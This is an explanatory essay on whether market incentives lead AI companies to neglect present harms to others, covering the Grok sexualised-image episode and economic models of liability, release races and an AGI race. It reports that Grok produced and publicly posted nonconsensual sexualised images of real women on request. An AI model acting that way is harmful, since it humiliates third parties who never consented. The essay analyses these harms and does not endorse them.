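# Commercial Incentives for AI Developers to Underweight Near-Term Harms to Others

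## The claim and the different things it can mean

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decide how much to spend on preventing harm from their products, but much of that harm falls on people who own no part of the company, including some who have never used the product. Critics argue that companies therefore give too little weight to the harm their systems do now. Some critics add that company leaders draw attention away from this harm by warning of future catastrophes. The same incentives can also support nearly the opposite view, that lawsuits and the loss of customers force companies to deal with present harms, while no company has much commercial reason to prevent a catastrophe.

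People often run these positions together and cite evidence for one in support of another. A single case helps to pull them apart.

### Who pays for a fake sexual image

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok did so and posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 of the images, and checked a selection by eye. From this they conservatively estimated that Grok had made 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, using a random sample of 20,000 images, estimated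 a total of more than three million sexualised images, including those of men and children.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, says Grok made sexual deepfakes of her. According to the summary of her court complaint in Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), she had posted a photo of herself in a fur coat and hijab. Strangers posted requests to Grok under the photo, and it replied with pictures of her in lingerie and without the hijab. She says she reported the pictures to X, which hid them from her but not from anyone else, and that the police later advised her to make her account private. No court has ruled on these allegations.

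If Al-Khatahtbeh's account is right, the strangers got the pictures they wanted, and they could get them free until 8 January, when X restricted image-making to paying users. X got traffic. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced on 6 January that engagement was the highest in the company's history, though Conger and colleagues note that he did not mention the images. Al-Khatahtbeh was humiliated and had to deal with the police, and neither the strangers nor X had to pay for that harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses this kind of harm as its example of a market failure. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

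Musk's companies have since begun to face some consequences. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok for a time, and in November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued the companies, as Rankin reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (2026). Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection act. Its attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that the January restriction merely made the abuse profitable. But the Virginia case depends on what the companies told consumers about their safeguards, and a woman in one of the pictures may not be a consumer. She might receive no money even if the state wins on every claim.

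The company, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors" who misused the tool and says it promptly tightened its protections. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The lawsuit would shift the cost to the user, but nearly a year after the flood of images, it is still not settled who will pay.

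### Terms, and who bears which harm

Al-Khatahtbeh's loss is an *externality*, a cost of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and so is missing from the price. A company's *internalised share* is the fraction of the harm that it bears itself, through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or lost reputation.

*Near-term harm* means damage that AI systems already cause or could cause with present abilities. It includes fraud, fake sexual images, biased decisions, misinformation, lost jobs and worsened mental illness. *Harm to others* is harm to people who neither own nor run the company. These people are either users or *third parties*, who neither bought nor used the product that harmed them. Al-Khatahtbeh is a less clear example of a third party because she had an account on X. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a clearer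 one from a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee, in which abusers took one plaintiff's yearbook and homecoming photographs and fed them to the chatbot.

*Diffuse harm* is harm spread thinly over many people, or hard to trace to one source, so that no victim has much reason or ability to sue. The Grok pictures are the standard example of an AI externality, but they are less diffuse than most AI harms, which makes them one of the easier examples for a court to handle. Each victim who finds a picture of herself knows she has been harmed, and the chatbot's own account posted it. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice in a phone call may never learn which company's software produced the voice.

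*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of mass death or comparable damage from AI. *Existential risk* is its extreme case, human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

A company's incentive to prevent a harm depends heavily on who suffers it.

| Who bears the harm | Example | What can bring the cost back to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | A business whose AI assistant gives its staff wrong answers | Cancelled contracts, contract claims |
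| Other user | Someone in crisis who gets a dangerous reply from a free chatbot | Lawsuits, bad publicity |
| Third party | A woman in a fake sexual image; a tenant whom biased software turns down | Lawsuits, if the victim can trace the harm; regulators |
| Worker | A contractor who labels violent material; an employee whom software replaces | Wages and labour law for the contractor, very little for the employee |
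| Society at large | A public that can trust less of what it reads | Regulation or taxes |

Developers usually have a commercial reason to avoid harming paying customers, because a product that keeps failing them loses sales. Protecting third parties, however, can conflict with the developer's commercial interests. The man who asked for the undressed picture was a satisfied user, and serving him better meant doing more harm to the person in it. A landlord may hardly notice when screening software wrongly rejects good tenants, so those errors may not reduce sales.

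Harms to workers are hard to classify. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, describe the contractors who label material so that companies can filter a model's worst output. They call the work repetitive and often traumatic. These workers have contracts, so the harm to them is part of a transaction, though a very unequal one. An employee who loses a job to software has no dealings with the developer, but economists do not usually count that loss as an externality in the strict sense, because it reaches the worker through wages and prices, as it would with any cheaper competitor. Anyone who thinks developers should be responsible for that loss therefore needs to argue from fairness.

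### Where the dispute came from

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, published a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signers included Musk. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms already occurring. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and attributed the race to build larger systems to decisions "driven by the profit motive".

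The bigger quarrel followed on 30 May, with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers did not ask anyone to set present harms aside. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks that the world had to address at the same time.

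Critics still objected, on different grounds. Hanna and Bender argued in August 2023 that corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" as a tactic, and that the public must not fall for this "maneuver". In the magazine Undark, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, granted that most signers he knew were sincere but argued that the warning suited their industry anyway. Repairing bias, surveillance and job losses takes staff and money, he reasoned, an expense shareholders dislike, while acting on a remote threat might take white papers, workshops and some donations to computer science departments. He added that talk of doom also advertises the product, since a technology that could end humanity must be powerful.

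Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the complaint in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* without accusing anyone. They argue that a new global priority displaces old ones because governments pass only so many laws in a year, funders have limited money, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. One of them is a vice president at Google, so it is hard to treat the dispute as one between industry and its critics.

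Some people refused to choose between addressing present harms and future risks. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, former White House adviser Alondra Nelson shared a separate statement and cited her policy working group's view that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention". Timnit Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed that statement.

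### Why "near-term" and "future" are poor opposites

Because of the quarrel, people still tend to sort AI risks into present and future ones. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) proposes dropping the words "near-term" and "long-term". They made some sense when researchers expected the decisive breakthroughs to be decades away. Many leading experts now expect them within years, and an event that may happen this decade is not "long-term" in any ordinary sense.

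The two labels also mix up when a harm happens with how large it is. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That danger comes from present abilities and is potentially catastrophic. Job losses, by contrast, could build up slowly over many years without killing anyone.

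The remedies for present and future harms also overlap. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. Richards and colleagues, who think extinction very unlikely, make a similar point about research into manipulative behaviour by AI systems, which is useful today whatever happens later. Any comparison of "present" and "future" effort therefore depends on how the person counting classifies a company's spending on such work.

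### Three claims and what would test them

The **neglect claim** is that companies give too little weight to present harms to others because they do not pay for them. In economic terms, a company takes too little care if spending another dollar on prevention would avert more than a dollar of harm, whoever suffers it. Nobody has the data to calculate this. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made fake intimate images of them, but Bengio and colleagues stress how little systematic data exists on how often such harms occur and how severe they are.

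Comparisons are more practical. The claim would be supported if a company tested hard for faults that annoy customers but barely tested for harm to strangers, or if managers rejected a cheap safeguard because it would slow growth. To test whether commercial incentives cause the neglect, we can look at what companies do when the amount they must pay for a harm changes. Companies that tighten up after a lawsuit, but only on the harm at issue, are behaving as the claim predicts. Costly precautions for third parties that no law or scandal had prompted would count against it. So would neglect that continues after a company has started to pay for the harm, since haste or conviction would then explain it better than a lack of financial consequences.

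The evidence from Grok is mixed. Under pressure from victims and governments, X restricted the chatbot's public account in January but left the separate app and website able to make sexual images in private, which fits the claim well. However, Jones argues in the lawsuit Rankin reports that most major developers had already designed their products to refuse sexualised images. If he is right, companies with much the same freedom to ignore the victims behaved differently. In that case, not having to pay for harm to others tempts a company to ignore it but does not determine what the company will do.

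The **distraction claim** is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. It has two versions, which need different evidence. The first, distraction *by intention*, is a claim about motives. Internal messages would be the best evidence for it. Public warnings about extinction from a company that lobbies against rules on present harms would be weaker evidence. Evidence against it would be that the company's leaders had the same fears before they had a company to protect, or that they support rules that would cost them money.

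*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, offers a blunter test: industry leaders who believe that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut their data centres at once. This test is weaker than it looks, because a leader who expects competitors to carry on may think closing one company's data centres would achieve nothing, and may sincerely want a government to stop everybody. Carrying on does show, however, that the leader has so far given up little by issuing the warning.

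Distraction *in effect* occurs when a warning about extinction crowds out other concerns, whether or not the warning is sincere. Häggström, whose own sympathies lie mostly with those who work on existential risk, describes two possibilities. If the attention available for AI's dangers is fixed, more for extinction means less for bias. If alarm about extinction increases the total, some of the new attention may go to bias, which may end up with more than it had before. Deciding between these possibilities requires measuring news coverage, funding and legislation before and after the warnings, or running experiments on what people care about after reading one.

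A single shift in coverage proves little. For instance, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio and colleagues present this change as a division of labour with other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, although it looks like crowding out. The report also still covers fake sexual images.

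The **rival claim** is that profit-seeking leads companies to neglect catastrophes more than present harms. Like the neglect claim, it assumes that companies have least reason to invest in safety where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A catastrophe would affect everyone and might come long after the decisions that caused it, and customers don't cancel subscriptions over it beforehand. The claim would gain support if companies fixed whatever got them sued but cut short their work on catastrophic risks under competitive pressure. The safeguards against biological weapons are some evidence against it, because companies have adopted most of them voluntarily.

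The rival claim is comparative, so both it and the neglect claim can be true. A company may spend too little on preventing both kinds of harm. How plausible the rival claim is also depends on which present harm is being compared. It is strongest when the comparison is with injuries to identifiable users, who can sue or leave, and much weaker when the comparison is with the gradual decline in the quality of public information, because nobody has an obvious lawsuit over that either.

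## Economic models of who pays for the harm

The neglect claim and its rival rest on the same textbook economic principle that a company takes care to the extent that it pays for the damage it causes. A worked example shows how large this effect can be and what researchers would need to measure to test whether it holds for AI.

### A company that pays part of the harm

Suppose a company's chatbot does $100 million of harm a year to other people if the company does nothing about it. The company can spend s million dollars on safeguards such as testing and filters, which brings the harm down to 100/(1 + s) million. The first million halves the harm, and each further million achieves less. The company pays a fraction a of whatever harm remains, and this fraction is its internalised share. Its yearly cost, in millions of dollars, is therefore

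s + a × 100/(1 + s).

The company keeps spending on safeguards as long as each extra dollar reduces its bill for harm by more than a dollar. An extra dollar reduces the bill by 100a/(1 + s)² dollars, so the company stops where (1 + s)² = 100a, or 1 + s = 10√a.

| Internalised share | Spending on safeguards ($m) | Remaining harm ($m) | Cost to the company ($m) | Cost to everyone ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
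| 100% | 9 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| 25% | 4 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| 4% | 1 | 50 | 3 | 51 |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Even the company that pays for all the harm leaves $10 million of it, because a tenth million dollars of safeguards would avert only about $0.9 million more. Continuing harm from a product is therefore weak evidence of neglect. Better evidence is the harm that one more dollar of safeguards would have averted, which is about $4 when the company pays for 25% of the harm and about $25 when it pays for 4%. A manager doesn't have to be callous to spend too little, because when the company pays for only 4% of the harm, spending $1 million on safeguards is its cheapest option.

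These figures are made up, and assuming a different relationship between spending and harm would change them. The direction of the result would stay the same as long as safeguards reduce harm with diminishing returns.

Safeguards can also reduce a company's sales, as they might have done with Grok. If every $1 million spent on safeguards also loses the company $3 million in profit, safeguards effectively cost four times as much. A company that bears 25% of the cost of harm then spends $1.5 million and leaves $40 million of harm. A company's share can also exceed 100%. If a scandal cost a company $2.25 in lost business for every dollar of harm, it would spend $14 million on safeguards, and the last dollar would avert only 44 cents of harm. A company that fears bad publicity may therefore spend too much on preventing the harms that attract it.

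### What goes into the share

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives three reasons why most companies in most industries sell reasonably safe products: customers avoid dangerous products, courts make companies pay for injuries, and regulators set rules. (Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time.) Customers, courts and fines affect a company's spending on safety through the internalised share. A rule that requires a particular test affects that spending directly, whatever the company pays for harm.

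The share has two parts. The legal part is the chance that victims trace the harm to the company, times the chance that they then sue, times the chance that they win, times the fraction of the harm that damages cover. The other part is the company's loss of customers and reputation, as a fraction of the harm. The numbers below are again invented, but they show how two kinds of harm could produce the shares of 25% and 4%.

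| | Serious injury to one user | Small losses to many strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Victims trace the harm to the company | 80% | 20% |
| They then sue | 50% | 10% |
| They then win | 50% | 50% |
| Fraction of the harm that damages cover | 100% | 100% |
| Legal part of the share | 20% | 1% |
| Lost customers and reputation | 5% | 3% |
| **Internalised share** | **25%** | **4%** |

Because the legal chances multiply, one low chance is enough to make the overall chance low, and diffuse harm lowers several at once. A tenant whom biased software turns down may never learn that software was involved. If a million people lose $100 each, none of them will pay a lawyer thousands of dollars to recover $100, but many would sue if the same total loss fell on a hundred people at $1 million each. A victim who does get to court still has to show that this company's product caused her loss, which is hard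 if the damage is a slow decline in how reliable information is.

The law can increase the share of the harm that a company pays for. Victims can pool their claims, a regulator can sue on behalf of people who would not sue themselves, and a court can award damages greater than the harm. If only one victim in five collects, damages of five times the harm bring the company's share to 100%. All of these remedies still require somebody to notice the harm and connect it to a company.

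Delayed payment also lowers the share of the harm that a company takes into account. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year treats a dollar due in ten years as worth 39 cents today, and the managers who made the decision may have left by then.

Pressure from customers is a poor substitute for courts when the victim is a third party, because someone who never used a product can't punish the company by giving the product up. Customers also need to be able to judge safety to reward it, and few can inspect a language model.

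### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

The table assumes that a company can pay what it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell worked out what happens when it can't. People who can't pay for all the damage they might cause have too little reason to reduce the risk. They also have too little reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses they would otherwise escape.

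The safeguard example can show this for a catastrophe. Suppose a company owns $40 billion and, without safeguards, its system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. Spending $s million on safeguards divides that chance by 1 + s. Suppose also that everyone would know who was responsible and that the courts would take everything the company had.

| Damage from the disaster | Internalised share | Company spends ($m a year) | Best for society ($m a year) |
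|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| $1 trillion | 4% | 1 | 9 |
| $10 trillion | 0.4% | 1 | about 31 |

The company spends the same amount in every row. Once the damage passes $40 billion, making the disaster worse adds nothing to the company's bill, so it adds nothing to the company's care. (Its leaders might have much more to lose than their shares, but that is a question about people and the model contains only a balance sheet.)

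*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models an AI developer with a similar cap. The developer can never owe more than its revenue for the period, so it ignores any harm above that amount. It may therefore release a moderately risky system at once without testing, because it keeps the profit if all goes well and its losses are limited if not.

One remedy is to charge the company in advance for the risk. A company with $40 billion can't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, but it can easily pay $100 million a year for a 1 in 10,000 chance of one. If the charge fell as the company added safeguards, the company would choose to spend the full $9 million on them. Guerreiro and colleagues find in their model that such charges work despite the cap, as long as the regulator and the company agree on the odds, which is a demanding condition for AI disasters.

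The judgment-proof problem also arises with harms short of catastrophe. A start-up with $2 million in the bank that sells an app for digitally undressing people in photographs can easily do more damage than it could pay for.

In these examples, the trillion-dollar disaster and the small losses to strangers both have a share of 4%, but for different reasons. Hardly anyone traces the small losses, whereas the disaster's victims may be unable to collect even if everyone knows who caused it. Which kind of harm actually has the lower share is an empirical question. The neglect claim holds only if the share for present harms is well below 100%, and the rival claim holds only if the share for catastrophes is even lower.

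Nobody has measured either. Doing so would require knowing the total harm, including harm to people who never noticed it, and everything the company paid or lost as a result. The formal models below take the company's liability as given and derive what the company would do, so they don't supply the missing measurements. They are useful mostly when the result is surprising.

### Harms that users miss and risks that developers doubt

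In a later version of the paper, also called *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model one developer and a population of N households over two periods. A household that buys the system benefits but may also be harmed, for instance if the system manipulates it into bad decisions. Each sale also harms everybody a little, for example by polarising politics. The developer suffers only as much of this shared harm as any single household does, so it considers one person's loss, while a planner acting for society would consider the losses of all N + 1 people.

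Suppose there are 999 households and one developer, the system is worth $50 to each buyer, and every sale costs each of these 1,000 people 10 cents. A sale then does $100 of harm for $50 of benefit. The developer still sells, because it collects $50 and loses only 10 cents, an internalised share of one in a thousand. If the cost per person were below 5 cents, the planner would also approve the sale, and if it were above $50, even the developer would stop. Between those two amounts, the developer sells when the planner would not. The developer also runs larger trials than the planner would, because it ignores most of the harm a trial does.

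Harm to users works differently because users who foresee it will pay less for the product. Guerreiro and colleagues use the economists' word "internality" for harm that people do to themselves because of misinformation, weak self-control or some other bias. Suppose an app is worth $20 a month to a user but does $15 of damage to the user's sleep and mood. Users who foresee the damage will pay at most $5, so the developer can charge a dollar more for every dollar of damage it removes. Its share of that harm is 100% even if nobody sues. Users who don't foresee the damage will pay $20, and the developer's share is zero unless some of them sue. Customers who don't notice that a product is harming them may therefore get no more protection from the market than strangers do.

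The standard remedy for an externality is a *Pigouvian tax*, a charge equal to the harm done to others. In this model, billing the developer afterwards for the actual harm is enough if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, the tax fails because the developer doesn't expect the bill. In the safeguard example, a company that is liable for all the harm, but believes it is a quarter as likely as it really is, spends $4 million and leaves $20 million of harm, the same as a company with a 25% share.

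This makes neglect hard to diagnose. From outside, a developer that doesn't expect to pay for a harm looks the same as one that sincerely doubts the harm will happen. A tax of four times the harm would correct for the developer's optimism in the example, but the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer was. It couldn't rely on asking, because the correct tax is higher for a more optimistic developer, so a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be worried. AI companies have been accused of exaggerating the dangers of their products, but this motive is hypothetical because the tax exists only in the model.

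Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control release directly. It either approves a system at once or limits it to a trial of a set size, and after the trial it permits or forbids general release. In the 2025 model, this achieves the best possible outcome even when the developer's liability is limited. Their conclusion was weaker in the earlier version because the developer also chose how novel a system to build, and could build something too risky before the regulator acted. That setup seems closer to how AI companies work.

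The result depends on some generous assumptions. The model treats the regulator's view of the risk as society's view and assumes that trial results are public. It also assumes that developers are more optimistic than everyone else, which Guerreiro and colleagues call natural. That may be so for everyday harms, but it may not be for catastrophe. If the company heads who signed the extinction statement meant it, they may be more worried than much of the public. Full liability would then make their companies more cautious than the public wanted, provided the companies could pay for the harm.

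### Passing the bill along the supply chain

Many people use AI through a product that one company has built on another company's model, which raises the question of which company should pay for any harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot, which might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider pays nothing directly.

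The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safe. Each firm then bargains with it over a fee, adds safety training of its own, and competes for customers. Accidents become rarer as the combined amount of safety training grows, with diminishing returns. The provider has some reason to invest because the firms will pay more for a safer model. But it gets only part of the extra value in the bargaining, so it may invest too little even for the industry's own good. Suppose, for instance, that firms pay subscription fees and do some safety training themselves, that the provider captures half the gain, and that its safety data transfers moderately well to the firms' tasks (a parameter value of 0.5). The provider then invests about a quarter of what would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would together be willing to pay it to do more, but each bargains with it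 separately.

The competing firms, by contrast, each invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Firms overinvest because winning those customers benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. This is an argument against the idea that competition always erodes safety.

However, when Tsoy compares the firms' safety spending with the level that is best for consumers and firms together, the firms overspend only if there are enough of them and their products are similar enough. In his formula, two firms never overspend, and three do so only if their products are close substitutes. This measure of welfare also leaves out harm for which nobody compensates the consumer. Including that harm, as an appendix does, usually raises the best level of safety spending. It can also lower it, because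 fewer accidents make the service cheaper to run, so firms sell more of it, and total harm can rise if each use does some harm that no training can remove. The model includes only firms and consumers and excludes catastrophic risks, so it covers the harms for which we would expect markets to work best.

His most useful result for the neglect claim concerns liability. If a government moves part of the travel agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and nobody's investment or profit changes. Creating new liability, for harm that no company paid for before, usually raises spending on safety. But it also makes the whole business less profitable, which tends to reduce that spending if training can't prevent much of the harm. So laws that only decide which company pays may do little for victims, while the total share of the harm that companies pay for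 matters a great deal. This assumes that the provider and the firms can bargain freely over both fees and safety work, which is doubtful for a small business that clicks "accept" on a large developer's terms.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival

The travel agencies compete partly by having fewer accidents. AI developers also compete to be first, which can make them less careful. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report's observation that market leaders tend to pull further ahead. They add that pressure to outpace rivals can lead companies to spend less time and money on managing risk.

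Their analysis begins with a single company. If its product is safe, the company earns a profit of 1 and consumers gain C. If the product is unsafe, it does damage D, of which the company pays L. The company makes the right decision about release when L = D/(1 + C), which is less than the full damage. This is because the company also ignores the consumers' gains, which can offset its ignoring part of the damage.

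Suppose that consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit, that an unsafe product would cause damage of 40, and that nobody can test the product before release. Releasing it is worthwhile for society if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 11. A company that would have to pay 10, a quarter of the damage, would accept risks up to the same limit. If it had to pay the full 40, it would refuse any risk above 1 in 41. If it had to pay only 2, it would accept risks of up to 1 in 3.

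A share below 100% therefore doesn't prove that a company releases products too readily. This qualifies the neglect claim less than it might seem to, because Choi and colleagues leave out how much a company spends on making its product safer. For that decision, the right share in the safeguard example is still 100%. Their rule also counts one person's gain against another's loss, even though the strangers who enjoyed Grok's pictures did nothing to compensate the women in them.

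With two companies, setting liability correctly is no longer enough. Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, liability equals one period's profit, and a test would reveal any danger for certain. A company that releases its product untested loses an average of 10% of one period's profit, so two companies that could make a binding agreement would both test first. But a company that releases a safe product first keeps most of the market when its rival arrives. If the two products' risks are moderately correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), there is about a 33% chance that both are safe and this advantage matters.

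Suppose the first company keeps 90% of the market instead of half. Going first then brings an expected gain of 0.13, which is more than the 0.10 it costs, so both companies release untested products. If the first company keeps 60%, the gain is only 0.03 and both wait. At 75% the gain is 0.08. Each company would then wait if it were sure its rival would wait, but would rush if it thought its rival was about to, because companies that enter together split the early loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out" and find that it makes premature release possible in many more situations. Similar products make the race worse, since they raise the chance that both products are safe and the companies have to share the market.

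Competition can also produce the opposite result. When tests are poor and the products are alike, a company can learn whether its own product is dangerous by watching what happens to its rival's. Each company would then rather let the other go first, and possibly neither releases early. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", meaning less entry than would maximise the companies' joint profit. But society does best if nobody releases early when the possible damage is large enough and the two periods count about equally.

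The paper describes the harm as catastrophic, but its model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and that the damage then stops. This assumption fits an image tool that a company can switch off better than a system that has escaped human control. Choi and colleagues suggest setting liability correctly and then reducing the advantage of being first, for example through public support for models that anyone can download. Where that isn't enough, they see a case for direct rules such as the European Union's AI Act.

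### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the extreme case, in which companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of winning, while safety slows it down but lowers the chance of what the paper calls "doom". When the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

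Once the number of companies passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value. In the University of Chicago public policy school's summary of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

A simplified example with numbers makes this less strange. Suppose five equal companies are racing to build AGI. Whoever wins, there is a 40% chance of doom, in which case every company loses 100. Otherwise, the winner gets a prize of 50. Winning is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, so no company would want to build AGI if it were the only one that could. But a company that drops out while the others continue still faces a 40% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 40. If it stays in, it has a one in five chance of winning and a 60% chance of avoiding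 doom, which gives it a 12% chance of the prize. That is worth 6 and reduces its expected loss to 34.

Each company would suffer fully from the catastrophe, but its internalised share should count only the harm it can avoid for itself by taking more care, since only that part should affect its behaviour. In a crowded race, that part may be close to nothing, because one company's restraint would hardly change the risk. Present harms are different. If one company stops its chatbot from making fake sexual images, a customer can go to another chatbot, but the company at least avoids lawsuits over images of its own.

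Here Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues seem to contradict Tsoy, in whose model competition makes firms spend more on safety. The difference is in what competition rewards. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs this year, whereas a company that slows down to make AGI safer helps everyone but may lose the race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described the same problem in 2019, noting that companies might all prefer to take more care but that each fears its rivals will not.

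In the model, limiting companies' resources does not always reduce risk. More resources for each company always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few companies they can also make it safer, because the companies spend some of the extra money on safety. When there are many companies, more resources increase the risk. A company that convincingly commits to going slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too, and a cautious public project might do the same. These results depend on assumptions about the size of the prize and the chance of doom, both of which are unknown.

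The model also offers a commercial explanation for why the leaders of AI companies warn about catastrophe while building as fast as they can, which critics often take as a sign of bad faith. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up. A company could therefore support regulation without being public-spirited or wanting to distract anyone. Its support would also be weak evidence of how it treats present harms. A rule that slowed every developer equally would make the race somewhat less dangerous, but it need not increase what any of them pays for scams or fake images, so a company could sincerely want the rule and still fight lawsuits over those harms.

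## Executives' personal exposure to present and future harms

The models above treat a company as one decision-maker with a balance sheet, but the people who run it also have lives, families, fortunes and reputations to lose. *Executive exposure* is what a company's leaders personally stand to lose or gain from a harm. It could explain, without assuming they are lying, why some leaders warn about extinction. AI might one day kill them too, but they are unlikely to experience present harms such as an AI system rejecting their rental application.

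### The argument from shared risk

The argument has three premises: extinction would kill executives along with everyone else, most present harms fall on people whose lives are unlike an executive's, and people pay more attention to dangers they share than to dangers only others face. If all three are true, leaders of AI companies will tend to care more about extinction than about present harms, even if they sincerely care about both.

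Extinction would by definition kill every executive alive at the time, but executives aren't as exposed as other people to every catastrophe. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, quotes Altman listing his preparations in case AI attacks, including guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he can fly to. These would hardly help against extinction, but they might in a pandemic or a breakdown of order, so a rich person is less exposed to those than most people. Delay also reduces exposure. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, notes that in many scenarios the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that caused it. An executive aged 60 may not expect to be alive by then.

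AI executives have little personal exposure to many present harms. They don't label violent material, and they could easily afford to lose a job to software. Most victims of fake sexual images are women, while the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are men. But a rich executive with hours of recorded interviews is a good target for voice-cloning fraud, and executives' children use chatbots too. If executives pay more attention to risks they share, they should take more interest in voice fraud and child safety than in biased tenant screening.

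The third premise is the least secure. AI Impacts notes that people commonly give much less weight to benefits for strangers in the future than to immediate benefits for themselves. This shows that people favour themselves, but not that they pay attention to a remote danger just because it threatens them. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online companion to a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, lists inventors harmed by their own work. One of Max Valier's experimental rocket engines exploded and killed him in 1930, and Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. Nobody has counted the inventors who took care because their own lives were at stake, so these cases show only that personal danger isn't always enough to make people careful.

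Even if all three premises hold, this motive is hard to distinguish from concern for others. A 1% chance of extinction equals about 80 million expected deaths, so an entirely unselfish leader who believed the 1% estimate would also rank extinction above biased software. Unlike an unselfish leader, however, one who worried mainly about shared risks would neglect a disaster that would kill millions of people in poor countries but spare California.

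### One person's share of an extinction

The main objection to the argument is that a person who dies in a catastrophe bears very little of its total harm. AI Impacts makes this point about people who care about humanity as well as about selfish ones. In one of its examples, someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet thinks there is a 1% chance that it will threaten humanity's existence. This person values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career. A 1% risk to that future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career, and calling off the project would set their career back by more than that.

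Money makes the gap easier to see. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that releasing a system adds 1% to the risk of extinction, that 8 billion people are alive, and that each life is worth $10 million, which is roughly the value American regulators use when they assess small risks of death. The expected cost to everyone is

0.01 × 8 billion × $10 million = $800 trillion.

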